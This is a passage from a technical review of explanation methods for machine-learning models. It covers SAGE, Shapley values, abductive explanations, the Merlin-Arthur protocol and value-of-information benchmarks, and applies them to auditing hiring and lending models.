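Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Understanding Global Feature Contributions With Additive Importance Measures*, score entries by how much they contribute to predictions across a whole dataset. They define the predictive power of a set $S$ of entries as

$$v(S)=\min_{\hat y}\mathbb E\,[\ell(\hat y,Y)]-\min_g \mathbb E\,[\ell(g(X_S),Y)],$$

where $\ell$ is a loss and $g$ can be any function of the shown entries. If the predictions are the lender's actions and $\ell$ is the lender's loss, $v(S)$ is the value of information of those entries. With logarithmic loss it is their mutual information with the class.

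Their method, SAGE (Shapley additive global importance), replaces the best function $g$ with a given model and averages the model's output over the hidden entries, given the shown ones. An entry's score is its Shapley value for the resulting predictive power. If the model outputs the true class probabilities and the loss is logarithmic, the score is a weighted average of the information that the entry adds to each set of other entries.

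Simpler methods evaluate each entry alone, or remove one entry and train a new model on the rest (ablation). The table compares the methods on the two coins and on a pair of identical entries, each of which determines the class.

| Method | Each of the two coins | Entry and copy, each |
|---|---|---|
| Entry alone | 0 bits | 1 bit |
| Ablation | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| SAGE | 0.5 bits | 0.5 bits |

Only SAGE's scores add up to the available 1 bit in both examples. But they don't show that someone who pays for each entry should buy both coins in the first example and only one entry in the second. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) reports counterexamples by Fryer, Strümke and Nguyen showing that Shapley's axioms don't guarantee a good choice of features.

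Covert and colleagues tested whether adding up the scores of a subset of entries predicts how well a model trained on only those entries performs. They trained new models on several thousand subsets per dataset and correlated the models' performance with the summed scores. As another comparison, they used a permutation test, which shuffles one column and measures the increase in loss.

| Dataset | SAGE | Permutation test | Entry alone | Ablation |
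|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank marketing | 0.994 | 0.992 | 0.967 | 0.978 |
| Bike demand | 0.982 | 0.980 | 0.959 | 0.965 |
| Credit quality | 0.957 | 0.957 | 0.954 | 0.262 |
| Breast cancer genes | 0.861 | 0.858 | 0.872 | −0.037 |
| Handwritten digits | 0.487 | 0.486 | 0.487 | −0.454 |

SAGE is clearly better than ablation when there are many entries, but it barely improves on the permutation test. For the digits, the summed scores account for less than a quarter of the variation in performance, so a single number per pixel is a poor summary of how much a set of pixels contributes to performance.

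SAGE was useful for finding corrupted data. When Covert and colleagues shifted the month column in the bank data by one, the column's SAGE score fell sharply, which identified it as the column that had made the model less accurate.

SAGE's definition requires the conditional data distribution, but in practice Covert and colleagues draw the hidden entries independently of the shown ones, as Kernel SHAP does. They call the resulting unrealistic inputs undesirable. Their proof that the estimates converge to the correct scores assumes sampling from the true conditional distribution, which their implementation doesn't do.

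### Does an explanation add anything?

An explanation is also a signal. Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, define it as a function of the model's input $x$ and prediction $\hat y$, and evaluate it by how much it improves decisions. They prove that it is worth nothing to an ideal decision-maker who already has $x$ and $\hat y$. Because these two determine the explanation $z$, seeing it doesn't change the probability of any state:

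$$p(s\mid x,\hat y,z)=p(s\mid x,\hat y).$$

The best action and its expected payoff therefore stay the same. By the same argument, an ideal decision-maker who has the model's whole input gains nothing from the prediction.

The ideal decision-maker knows the exact probability of disease given any possible X-ray, which no doctor does. So explanations can still be useful, but the result means that they can help only by making up for people's limitations. Guo and colleagues describe people who take in only part of the input, and others who judge the probabilities correctly but choose badly. An explanation can help both, in the same way that the extra column helps the logistic regression. Someone with no idea how inputs, predictions and outcomes are related can benefit only if the explanation gives information about the outcome directly.

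The proof requires that the explanation depend only on $x$ and $\hat y$. This requirement fails for an auditor trying to find out how an unknown model works, because a Shapley value also depends on the model's outputs for other inputs. For example, the Shapley values of one decision add up to the output minus the average output, so an auditor who also has the output can calculate the average. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) uses this fact to prove that Shapley values are informative about decision trees of limited depth.

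### Benchmarks for explanations

Guo and colleagues propose three measures. Here $A$ stands for the decisions people make without the explanation, and $B$ for the average payoff they actually achieve.

| Measure | Definition | What it compares |
|---|---|---|
| Theoretic value | $R_X-R_\varnothing$ | An ideal decision-maker with the input and one without it |
| Human-complementary value | $R_X-R_A$ | An ideal decision-maker with the input and one who sees only people's decisions |
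| Behavioural value | $B_{\text{with}}-B_{\text{without}}$ | People with and without the explanation |

Suppose a loan officer refuses half of the applicants with late payments, chosen at random, and lends to everyone else. The officer earns 0.26 per applicant, and an ideal decision-maker who sees only the officer's decisions can't do better. If the late-payment record is the only useful information in the file, the theoretic value is 0.32 and the human-complementary value is 0.16. An explanation that draws attention to late payments can improve this officer's result by at most 0.16.

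But there can be much to gain even when the human-complementary value is low. An officer who mistakenly lends only to people with late payments loses 0.32 per applicant. An ideal decision-maker who saw these decisions would do the opposite and earn 0.42, so the human-complementary value is zero. A good explanation could still raise the officer's result by 0.74.

The theoretic value is the same for every explanation, so Guo and colleagues also calculate $R_Z-R_\varnothing$, the value of the explanation alone. This measure rewards encoding, so the code that shows the sea for boats and the sky for islands gets the highest possible value.

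When the payoffs are uncertain, Guo and colleagues suggest using a signal's lowest value over all thresholds at which a person might switch between two actions. Their formula includes thresholds from 0 to 1, but no signal improves the decision at a threshold of 0, so the lowest value is always zero. The method needs a narrower range, such as the thresholds that real lenders might use.

### Experiments with people and simulated decision-makers

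The evidence that explanations improve decisions is weak. Guo and colleagues cite a meta-analysis, which they say covers 370 studies, that found no significant improvement from adding explanations to AI assistance. They also reanalysed two earlier experiments, one in which people had to detect fake hotel reviews and another in which they judged whether reviews of books and beer were positive.

| Task | Explanation | Change in accuracy | 95% interval |
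|---|---|---|---|
| Fake hotel reviews | Highlighted words | +0.10 | 0.07 to 0.13 |
| Fake hotel reviews | Similar reviews | +0.08 | 0.04 to 0.11 |
| Fake hotel reviews | Randomly highlighted words | +0.07 | 0.03 to 0.10 |
| Book reviews | Four kinds | 0.00 to +0.01 | −0.01 to 0.02 overall |
| Beer reviews | Four kinds | −0.02 to 0.00 | −0.03 to 0.01 overall |

Random highlighting contains no information about which words matter, but it helped almost as much as real highlighting. Perhaps any highlighting makes people read more carefully. Without this comparison, the whole gain would have seemed to come from the explanation's content.

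In the book and beer tasks, the explanations added almost no information to people's unaided decisions. Guo and colleagues say their framework would have predicted the lack of improvement. They already knew the results, so a prediction made before a new experiment would be stronger evidence.

Their medical example uses chest X-rays and blood tests from a hospital database. The decision is whether to do an invasive test. Testing has a payoff of 1 if the patient has heart disease and 0 otherwise, and not testing has a payoff of 0.5. The X-rays are worth about 0.12, roughly a quarter of the payoff without them. Two kinds of similar case, one with the same predicted class and one with a different class, were each worth more on their own than Shapley values or LIME, another scoring method, but all four were worth far less than the X-rays.

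The human-complementary value in this example was also about 0.12, which implies that the human decisions carried almost no useful information. However, Guo and colleagues generated these decisions by applying a fixed rule to the radiologists' reports, rather than using actual decisions by doctors.

In the last experiment, an auditor had to tell whether a language model had been trained on toxic comments. The explanations were features from a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks the model's internal activity into simpler parts. Three features came within about 4 per cent of the achievable value. But when another language model, Qwen3-14B, acted as the auditor, its accuracy rose by only 0.02 with three features and 0.04 with five, so it used little of the available information. The proof that explanations add nothing doesn't apply here, because the features depend on which model produced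 the text. The experiment therefore shows how an explanation can be valuable even to an ideal auditor, but not how well people would use it.

### Do these measures avoid the data distribution?

The value of information depends on the joint distribution of the signal and the state, but not on how the rest of the input varies. For the late-payment record, that joint distribution consists of four proportions, which a lender can estimate by counting past applicants. With 1,000 applicants, the standard error of the estimated value is about 0.03, regardless of how many other columns the file has.

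The count requires outcomes for a representative group of applicants, but a bank usually learns only whether the applicants it accepted default. The medical example has the same difficulty, since doctors don't learn whether untested patients have the disease.

When there are many signals, counting fails, as it does for precision. In the extreme case, the signal is an application number that occurs only once. Someone who looks up past outcomes by application number would appear to earn 0.70 per applicant, as much as with perfect foresight, but the lookup is useless for the next applicant.

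Guo and colleagues avoid this by sorting similar inputs into groups and treating the group as the signal. In most of their experiments, they tried 10 to 100 groups and accepted a grouping only if the payoff on the training cases exceeded the payoff on held-out cases by less than 0.01. Grouping makes the estimate more reliable, but the estimate then measures the value of knowing the group, which can be much lower than the value of seeing the full X-ray or review. They warn that people who see the original inputs could therefore beat the supposed upper limit. Participants in the review experiments saw the original texts, so the benchmarks there aren't strict limits.

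The estimates may also be too high. For the hotel reviews, Guo and colleagues report that people's unaided decisions were worth about 0.1, or a fifth of the theoretic value, which would then be about 0.5. Since guessing the more common class is right at least half the time, a value of 0.5 implies that the ideal decision-maker has almost perfect accuracy. That seems implausible when the signal is only a group of similar reviews.

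The alternative is to train a decision rule on the signal and use its measured improvement over the best constant action as a lower bound on the value of information. This works well for a few signals chosen in advance, but arbitrary subsets of a large input would each need their own rule. *Disentangled Feature Importance* (2025) points out that Shapley importance measures need a separate estimate for every subset sampled. A single predictor trained on random masks can replace these rules, but one can check it only on average, not for a particular patch of one image.

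## Which definition suits which purpose?

The definitions disagree even when an input has only two yes-or-no entries. Suppose a dataset records whether each photograph contains a horse ($x_1$) and whether it carries a source tag ($x_2$). Half the photographs have both and half have neither. A horse detector outputs $x_1$, a tag detector outputs $x_2$, and a strict detector outputs 1 only if both entries are 1. All three agree on every photograph in the dataset. The table shows the explanation under each definition when a detector outputs 1 for a photograph with a horse and a tag.

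| Definition | Horse detector | Tag detector | Strict detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abductive explanations | {1} | {2} | {1,2} |
| Interventional Shapley values | 0.5 and 0 | 0 and 0.5 | 0.25 and 0.25 |
| Conditional Shapley values | 0.25 and 0.25 | 0.25 and 0.25 | 0.25 and 0.25 |
| Abductive explanations, given $x_1=x_2$ | {1} and {2} | {1} and {2} | {1} and {2} |
| Precision of either entry alone | 1 | 1 | 1 |
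| Value of either entry alone | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The last row is for someone who scores 1 for guessing the output correctly and 0 otherwise. They score 0.5 on average without any information and 1 after seeing either entry, so also seeing the other entry would not raise their score.

Only the definitions in the first two rows distinguish the detectors, because they depend on the outputs for a horse without a tag and a tag without a horse, which never occur in the collection. The other definitions use only the outputs for photographs that do occur, so they give the same result for any classifiers that agree on those photographs. Neither more data from the same source nor a perfect model of the data distribution would change this. The first two definitions therefore describe the classifier's function, while the others describe what the data lets someone infer about its output.

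The Merlin-Arthur protocol can't explain these detectors directly because they don't accept partial inputs. Arthur would have to learn to reproduce their outputs, and the same Arthur would work for all three detectors. He could safely rely on either entry, as with the water in the ship example. Merlin's features would show which entry Arthur uses, but not which entry the horse detector uses.

Interventional Shapley values don't describe the function completely either. A lenient detector that outputs 1 for a horse or a tag gets a score of 0.25 for each feature, as the strict detector does. The lenient detector's abductive explanations are {1} and {2}, whereas the strict detector's only explanation is {1,2}.

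Interventional and conditional scores can differ even when features are imperfectly correlated. In an example from *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values*, the classifier outputs the first entry of its input, and the second entry equals the first with probability $p$. The second entry's interventional score is always zero because the classifier doesn't use it. For the input (1,1), its conditional score is $(2p-1)/4$, or 0.2 if the entries agree 90 per cent of the time.

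### Can better rules about possible inputs help?

Cooper and Amgoud (2024), in *Abductive Explanations of Classifiers under Constraints*, call an explanation superfluous if it is correct only because of a constraint, like the tag for the horse detector. They propose dropping an explanation if another one covers all the same possible inputs and more. For example, if a classifier outputs 1 for anyone who is a woman or pregnant, they keep "woman" and drop "pregnant", because they assume that only women can be pregnant.

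This doesn't help with the horse and the tag, because they cover exactly the same photographs. The strictest version keeps only one of several equivalent explanations but doesn't specify which, so the tag could still be the explanation for the horse detector.

Preferring wide coverage can even select an entry that the classifier doesn't use. In another of their examples, a classifier outputs its last entry, and a constraint makes that entry 1 exactly when at least half of the others are 1. If there are 20 others and all are 1, any ten of them form a superfluous explanation. The coverage rule removes all 184,756 of these and keeps the last entry. But a classifier that counts the 20 entries and ignores the last one would give the same outputs on every possible input, so the rule would explain that classifier's decision by the last entry too.

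Comparing coverage is also computationally hard. For classifiers in general, deciding whether an explanation passes the test is $\Pi_2^P$-complete. The class $\Pi_2^P$ consists of the complements of problems in $\Sigma_2^P$ and is probably harder than NP.

Explanations are easy to compute if they only have to hold for the inputs in a dataset. With $m$ data points and $n$ entries, the deletion algorithm takes on the order of $mn^2$ steps, or about four million for 10,000 people and 20 columns. It works even if the classifier's parameters are secret. However, the explanations can contradict each other on new inputs. Cooper and Amgoud give the example of a mouse that counts as a mammal because it feeds its young milk, and an eagle that doesn't because it lays eggs. A platypus does both, so the two explanations put it in opposite classes.

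### The definitions side by side

| Definition | What it explains | What the user must know or trust | Cost | Guarantee | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional Shapley value | An existing model | An estimate of the conditional distribution or expected output | An estimate for each sampled subset | Average error only | Credit for unused entries |
| Interventional Shapley value | An existing model | The model's outputs on spliced inputs | Thousands of model evaluations per case | A limit on sampling error | Dependence on unrealistic inputs |
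| Abductive explanation | An existing model | The function and the permitted values | Low for decision trees, high for neural networks | Holds for every permitted input | Explanations that contain almost the whole input |
| Abductive explanation with constraints | An existing model | Also the rules for possible inputs | Higher still if coverage matters | Holds for every possible input | Unused entries in explanations |
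| Merlin-Arthur protocol | A classifier trained for the purpose | Representative test data, a capable Morgana and low asymmetric feature correlation | Training three players | A lower bound on average precision | A weak Morgana, or misleading correlations in the data |
| Value of information | A decision, with or without a model | Payoffs and past outcomes | Low for a few signals | A lower bound from tested decision rules | No indication of what a model uses |

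### Auditing a firm's hiring decisions

Wäldchen and colleagues suggest that regulators could require high completeness and soundness from commercial classifiers, such as those used in hiring. The class is then the firm's own decision to hire or refuse. The firm's Merlin shows Arthur part of each application, Arthur decides, and an auditor tests Arthur with an independent Morgana. They only sketch the idea, but one can work out what the auditor would need from the firm:

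- Complete applications from a representative sample of people, including those it refused, with every column that Merlin could have shown.
- The decision in each case and the feature Merlin showed. The firm must record the feature at the time, or it could later pick a more presentable one that Arthur also accepts.
- A fixed copy of Arthur that the auditor can run privately. If the firm ran Arthur itself, it could recognise the auditor's queries and answer "Don't know".

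Morgana also needs Arthur's parameters if she is an optimiser that follows gradients. The firm can keep Merlin's parameters and its training data secret. The audit then has four steps:

1. The auditor shows Arthur the recorded features again and compares his answers with the decisions. If Arthur answered "Don't know" and a manager decided instead, the feature doesn't explain the decision, and the auditor has to examine that case separately.
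2. Morgana searches each application for a feature of the permitted size that makes Arthur give the opposite answer. The auditor records how often she succeeds among hired and among refused applicants.
3. The auditor adds a margin for sampling error and calculates a lower bound on precision for an assumed value of $\kappa/\alpha$.
4. The auditor lists the columns that Merlin showed for hires and refusals, looking for sex, race and anything closely related to them.

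The auditor can also show Arthur only an applicant's sex. If Arthur returns a decision, he accepts sex as sufficient evidence, even if Merlin never shows it.

The bound should be calculated separately for hires and refusals, because the theorem's single figure of 0.98 hides the difference between them. Suppose 100 of 1,000 applicants got the job, Arthur decided every case correctly, and Morgana succeeds for 2 per cent of each group. She then gets Arthur to answer "hire" for 18 people whom the firm refused. If $\kappa/\alpha=1$, up to 18 in 118 applicants with a typical feature shown for a hire may have been refused, so the guaranteed precision for hires is only 0.85. For refusals it is 0.998, but even a feature that every applicant shares would have a precision of 0.9.

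The auditor needs about as much computing power as the firm because, when Morgana misses a misleading feature, the measured soundness is the same as if none existed. Suppose the classes are equally common and 20 per cent of the applications in each contain a feature that would mislead Arthur. If Morgana finds one in only 5 per cent of those applications, the auditor measures a soundness of 99 per cent. With $\kappa=1$, an auditor who assumes that she is as capable as Merlin would calculate a precision of at least 0.99. But if Merlin always finds his features, the correct relative success rate is 0.05, and the guaranteed precision is only 0.83.

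A regulator could avoid this contest by limiting how many columns Merlin may show. An application with 50 columns has 20,876 features of at most three columns, so Morgana could try them all. When the columns have few possible values, features this small also tend to recur, so the auditor can often measure precision by counting, without assuming anything about $\kappa$. For continuous columns or free text, the auditor still has to rely on the theorem.

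Abductive explanations and interventional scores for an ordinary hiring model would be less suitable here because they depend on outputs for applications that nobody submits. The firm can change those outputs without affecting any real decision. According to Wäldchen and colleagues, this is how Slack and colleagues manipulated Shapley scores. The protocol avoids the problem because Merlin and Morgana select only from real applications.

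### Correlated attributes and causes

A successful audit establishes that the features Merlin shows are informative about the decisions, but not that they are acceptable reasons. In the census experiment, Merlin could avoid showing sex by showing relationship status, which is legitimate evidence of sex under the protocol. Wäldchen and colleagues leave it to society to decide whether using such a feature is discrimination.

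The auditor can at least measure the correlation. Suppose Merlin often shows a career break as the reason for a refusal, and 80 per cent of applicants with a career break are women, compared with half of all applicants. Refusals for this reason would then affect women disproportionately. Whether the firm may use career breaks depends on how relevant they are to the job and on what the law accepts as a justification.

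The same question divides researchers who use Shapley values. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) describes a debate about "indirect influence". The classic case is redlining, where a lender who refuses loans in certain neighbourhoods can exclude a racial group without using race as an input. A conditional score may give race credit here, which Adler and colleagues would welcome, while an interventional score gives it none. Chen and colleagues also see conditional scores as a way to detect such bias, but note that one could simply check which inputs are correlated with the sensitive attribute.

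An auditor reading a report based on Shapley values should check which formula it uses, because the labels aren't reliable. For example, *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) compares the two kinds of score in a test for equal treatment. It lists Aas and colleagues under the interventional approach, although they estimate conditional expectations.

A protected attribute can also appear in an explanation because it is a suppressor variable, as Haufe and colleagues warn. Suppose scores on a recruitment test fall with age for reasons unrelated to the job, and the firm adjusts for this. Its decisions could then be independent of age, yet Merlin would have to show age together with the test score. Banning age from explanations would push the firm towards using the raw score, which puts older applicants at a disadvantage.

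Applicants also can't rely on Merlin's feature to learn what to change. Suppose someone applying for a driving job has neither a licence nor experience, and either lack is enough for rejection. Merlin shows the missing licence. If the applicant gets one, they are still rejected, and Merlin can show the missing experience instead. A contrastive explanation would contain both, because the applicant needs both to get the job.

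The protocol can't determine whether experience causes people to drive better when the data show only that experience and good performance occur together. Wäldchen and colleagues mention work by Chang and colleagues on adapting such games to find causal features.

### Finding a wrong cue in an existing model

An engineer who suspects that a horse classifier relies on the source tag needs a definition that describes the function. Conditional scores can't separate the horse from the tag if they always occur together. The protocol would train a new classifier, which might rely on a different cue. The value of information can't separate the two cues either, because both predict the class equally well.

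Interventional scores suit debugging, and *Local Additive Feature Attribution* recommends them for it, on the assumption that one can change the features independently. It also reports that Aas and colleagues preferred conditional scores for risk management, because interventional scores can be implausibly large for highly correlated features. An engineer can limit this problem by using interventional scores only to find suspicious regions, then testing those regions with edited photographs.

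| Detector | Horse, no tag | Tag, no horse |
|---|---|---|
| Horse | 1 | 0 |
| Tag | 0 | 1 |
| Strict | 0 | 0 |
| Lenient | 1 | 1 |

These two inputs distinguish all four detectors. With a real network, the engineer would remove the tag from several hundred photographs of horses and add it to several hundred others. Editing can affect the output, so the engineer should also cover or change an area of the same size elsewhere in each photograph. The test works only for cues that someone has already thought of, and its results are guaranteed only for the edited photographs.

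If the network is small enough to verify, an abductive explanation that leaves out the tag guarantees that changing the tag can't change this decision while the selected pixels stay the same. Such verification is rarely practical for large image networks.

A region that a classifier uses isn't necessarily a wrong cue. Haufe and colleagues point out that lighting and weather can act as suppressor variables in images. A classifier may use a patch of background to judge how bright the scene is and correct the colour of the animal accordingly. Removing that patch lowers accuracy, so it counts as important under the usual tests, and an engineer might take it for a shortcut. Checking whether the patch is associated with the class in the data helps, because a shortcut such as the tag is associated with the class, unlike a pure correction. But a feature that is informative only in combination with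 another, like one of the two coins, would also show no association on its own.

### Deciding a loan application

A loan officer wants to know whether an applicant will repay, and whether it's worth asking for another document before deciding. Whether to request the document depends on the value of the information in it, regardless of which entries the bank's model uses. Whether to lend depends on the default risk given everything in the file. In the earlier example, the lender should refuse if that risk is above one third.

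An abductive explanation can't replace this calculation, because the model may be wrong about the applicant. Precision comes closer if it is measured against actual repayment. If 90 per cent of people with a feature repay, lending to them is profitable on average. But the officer can see the rest of the file, which may put this applicant's risk of default well above 10 per cent.

Officers sometimes know things that aren't in the file, perhaps from an interview. Guo and colleagues suggest testing for this by comparing the best possible result from the file alone with the best possible from the file and the officer's decisions together. If the best average profit per applicant is 0.42 with the file alone and 0.45 with both, the officer's decisions contain extra information worth 0.03 per applicant. Guo and colleagues note that in such cases a simple statement of the model's accuracy can be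 more useful than a detailed explanation, because it helps people judge when to rely on their own knowledge.

An applicant who wants to know how to get a loan needs a contrastive explanation. Suppose the application has two entries, a steady job and a bank account, and the applicant has neither. One model requires only the job, another only the account, and a third both. If every past applicant had both or neither, definitions based on past applicants give the same answer for all three models. However, the applicant may not be able to change one entry alone, for instance if employers pay only into bank accounts.

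The officer also needs to know how the model works when an applicant is unlike any in the records. If someone has a job but no account, the officer has no similar cases to use in estimating the risk or the value of another document. A model that uses only the job recommends the loan, while one that uses only the account recommends refusal. An abductive explanation identifies the entry the recommendation depends on, but the past data can't show whether having a job or having an account makes people repay.
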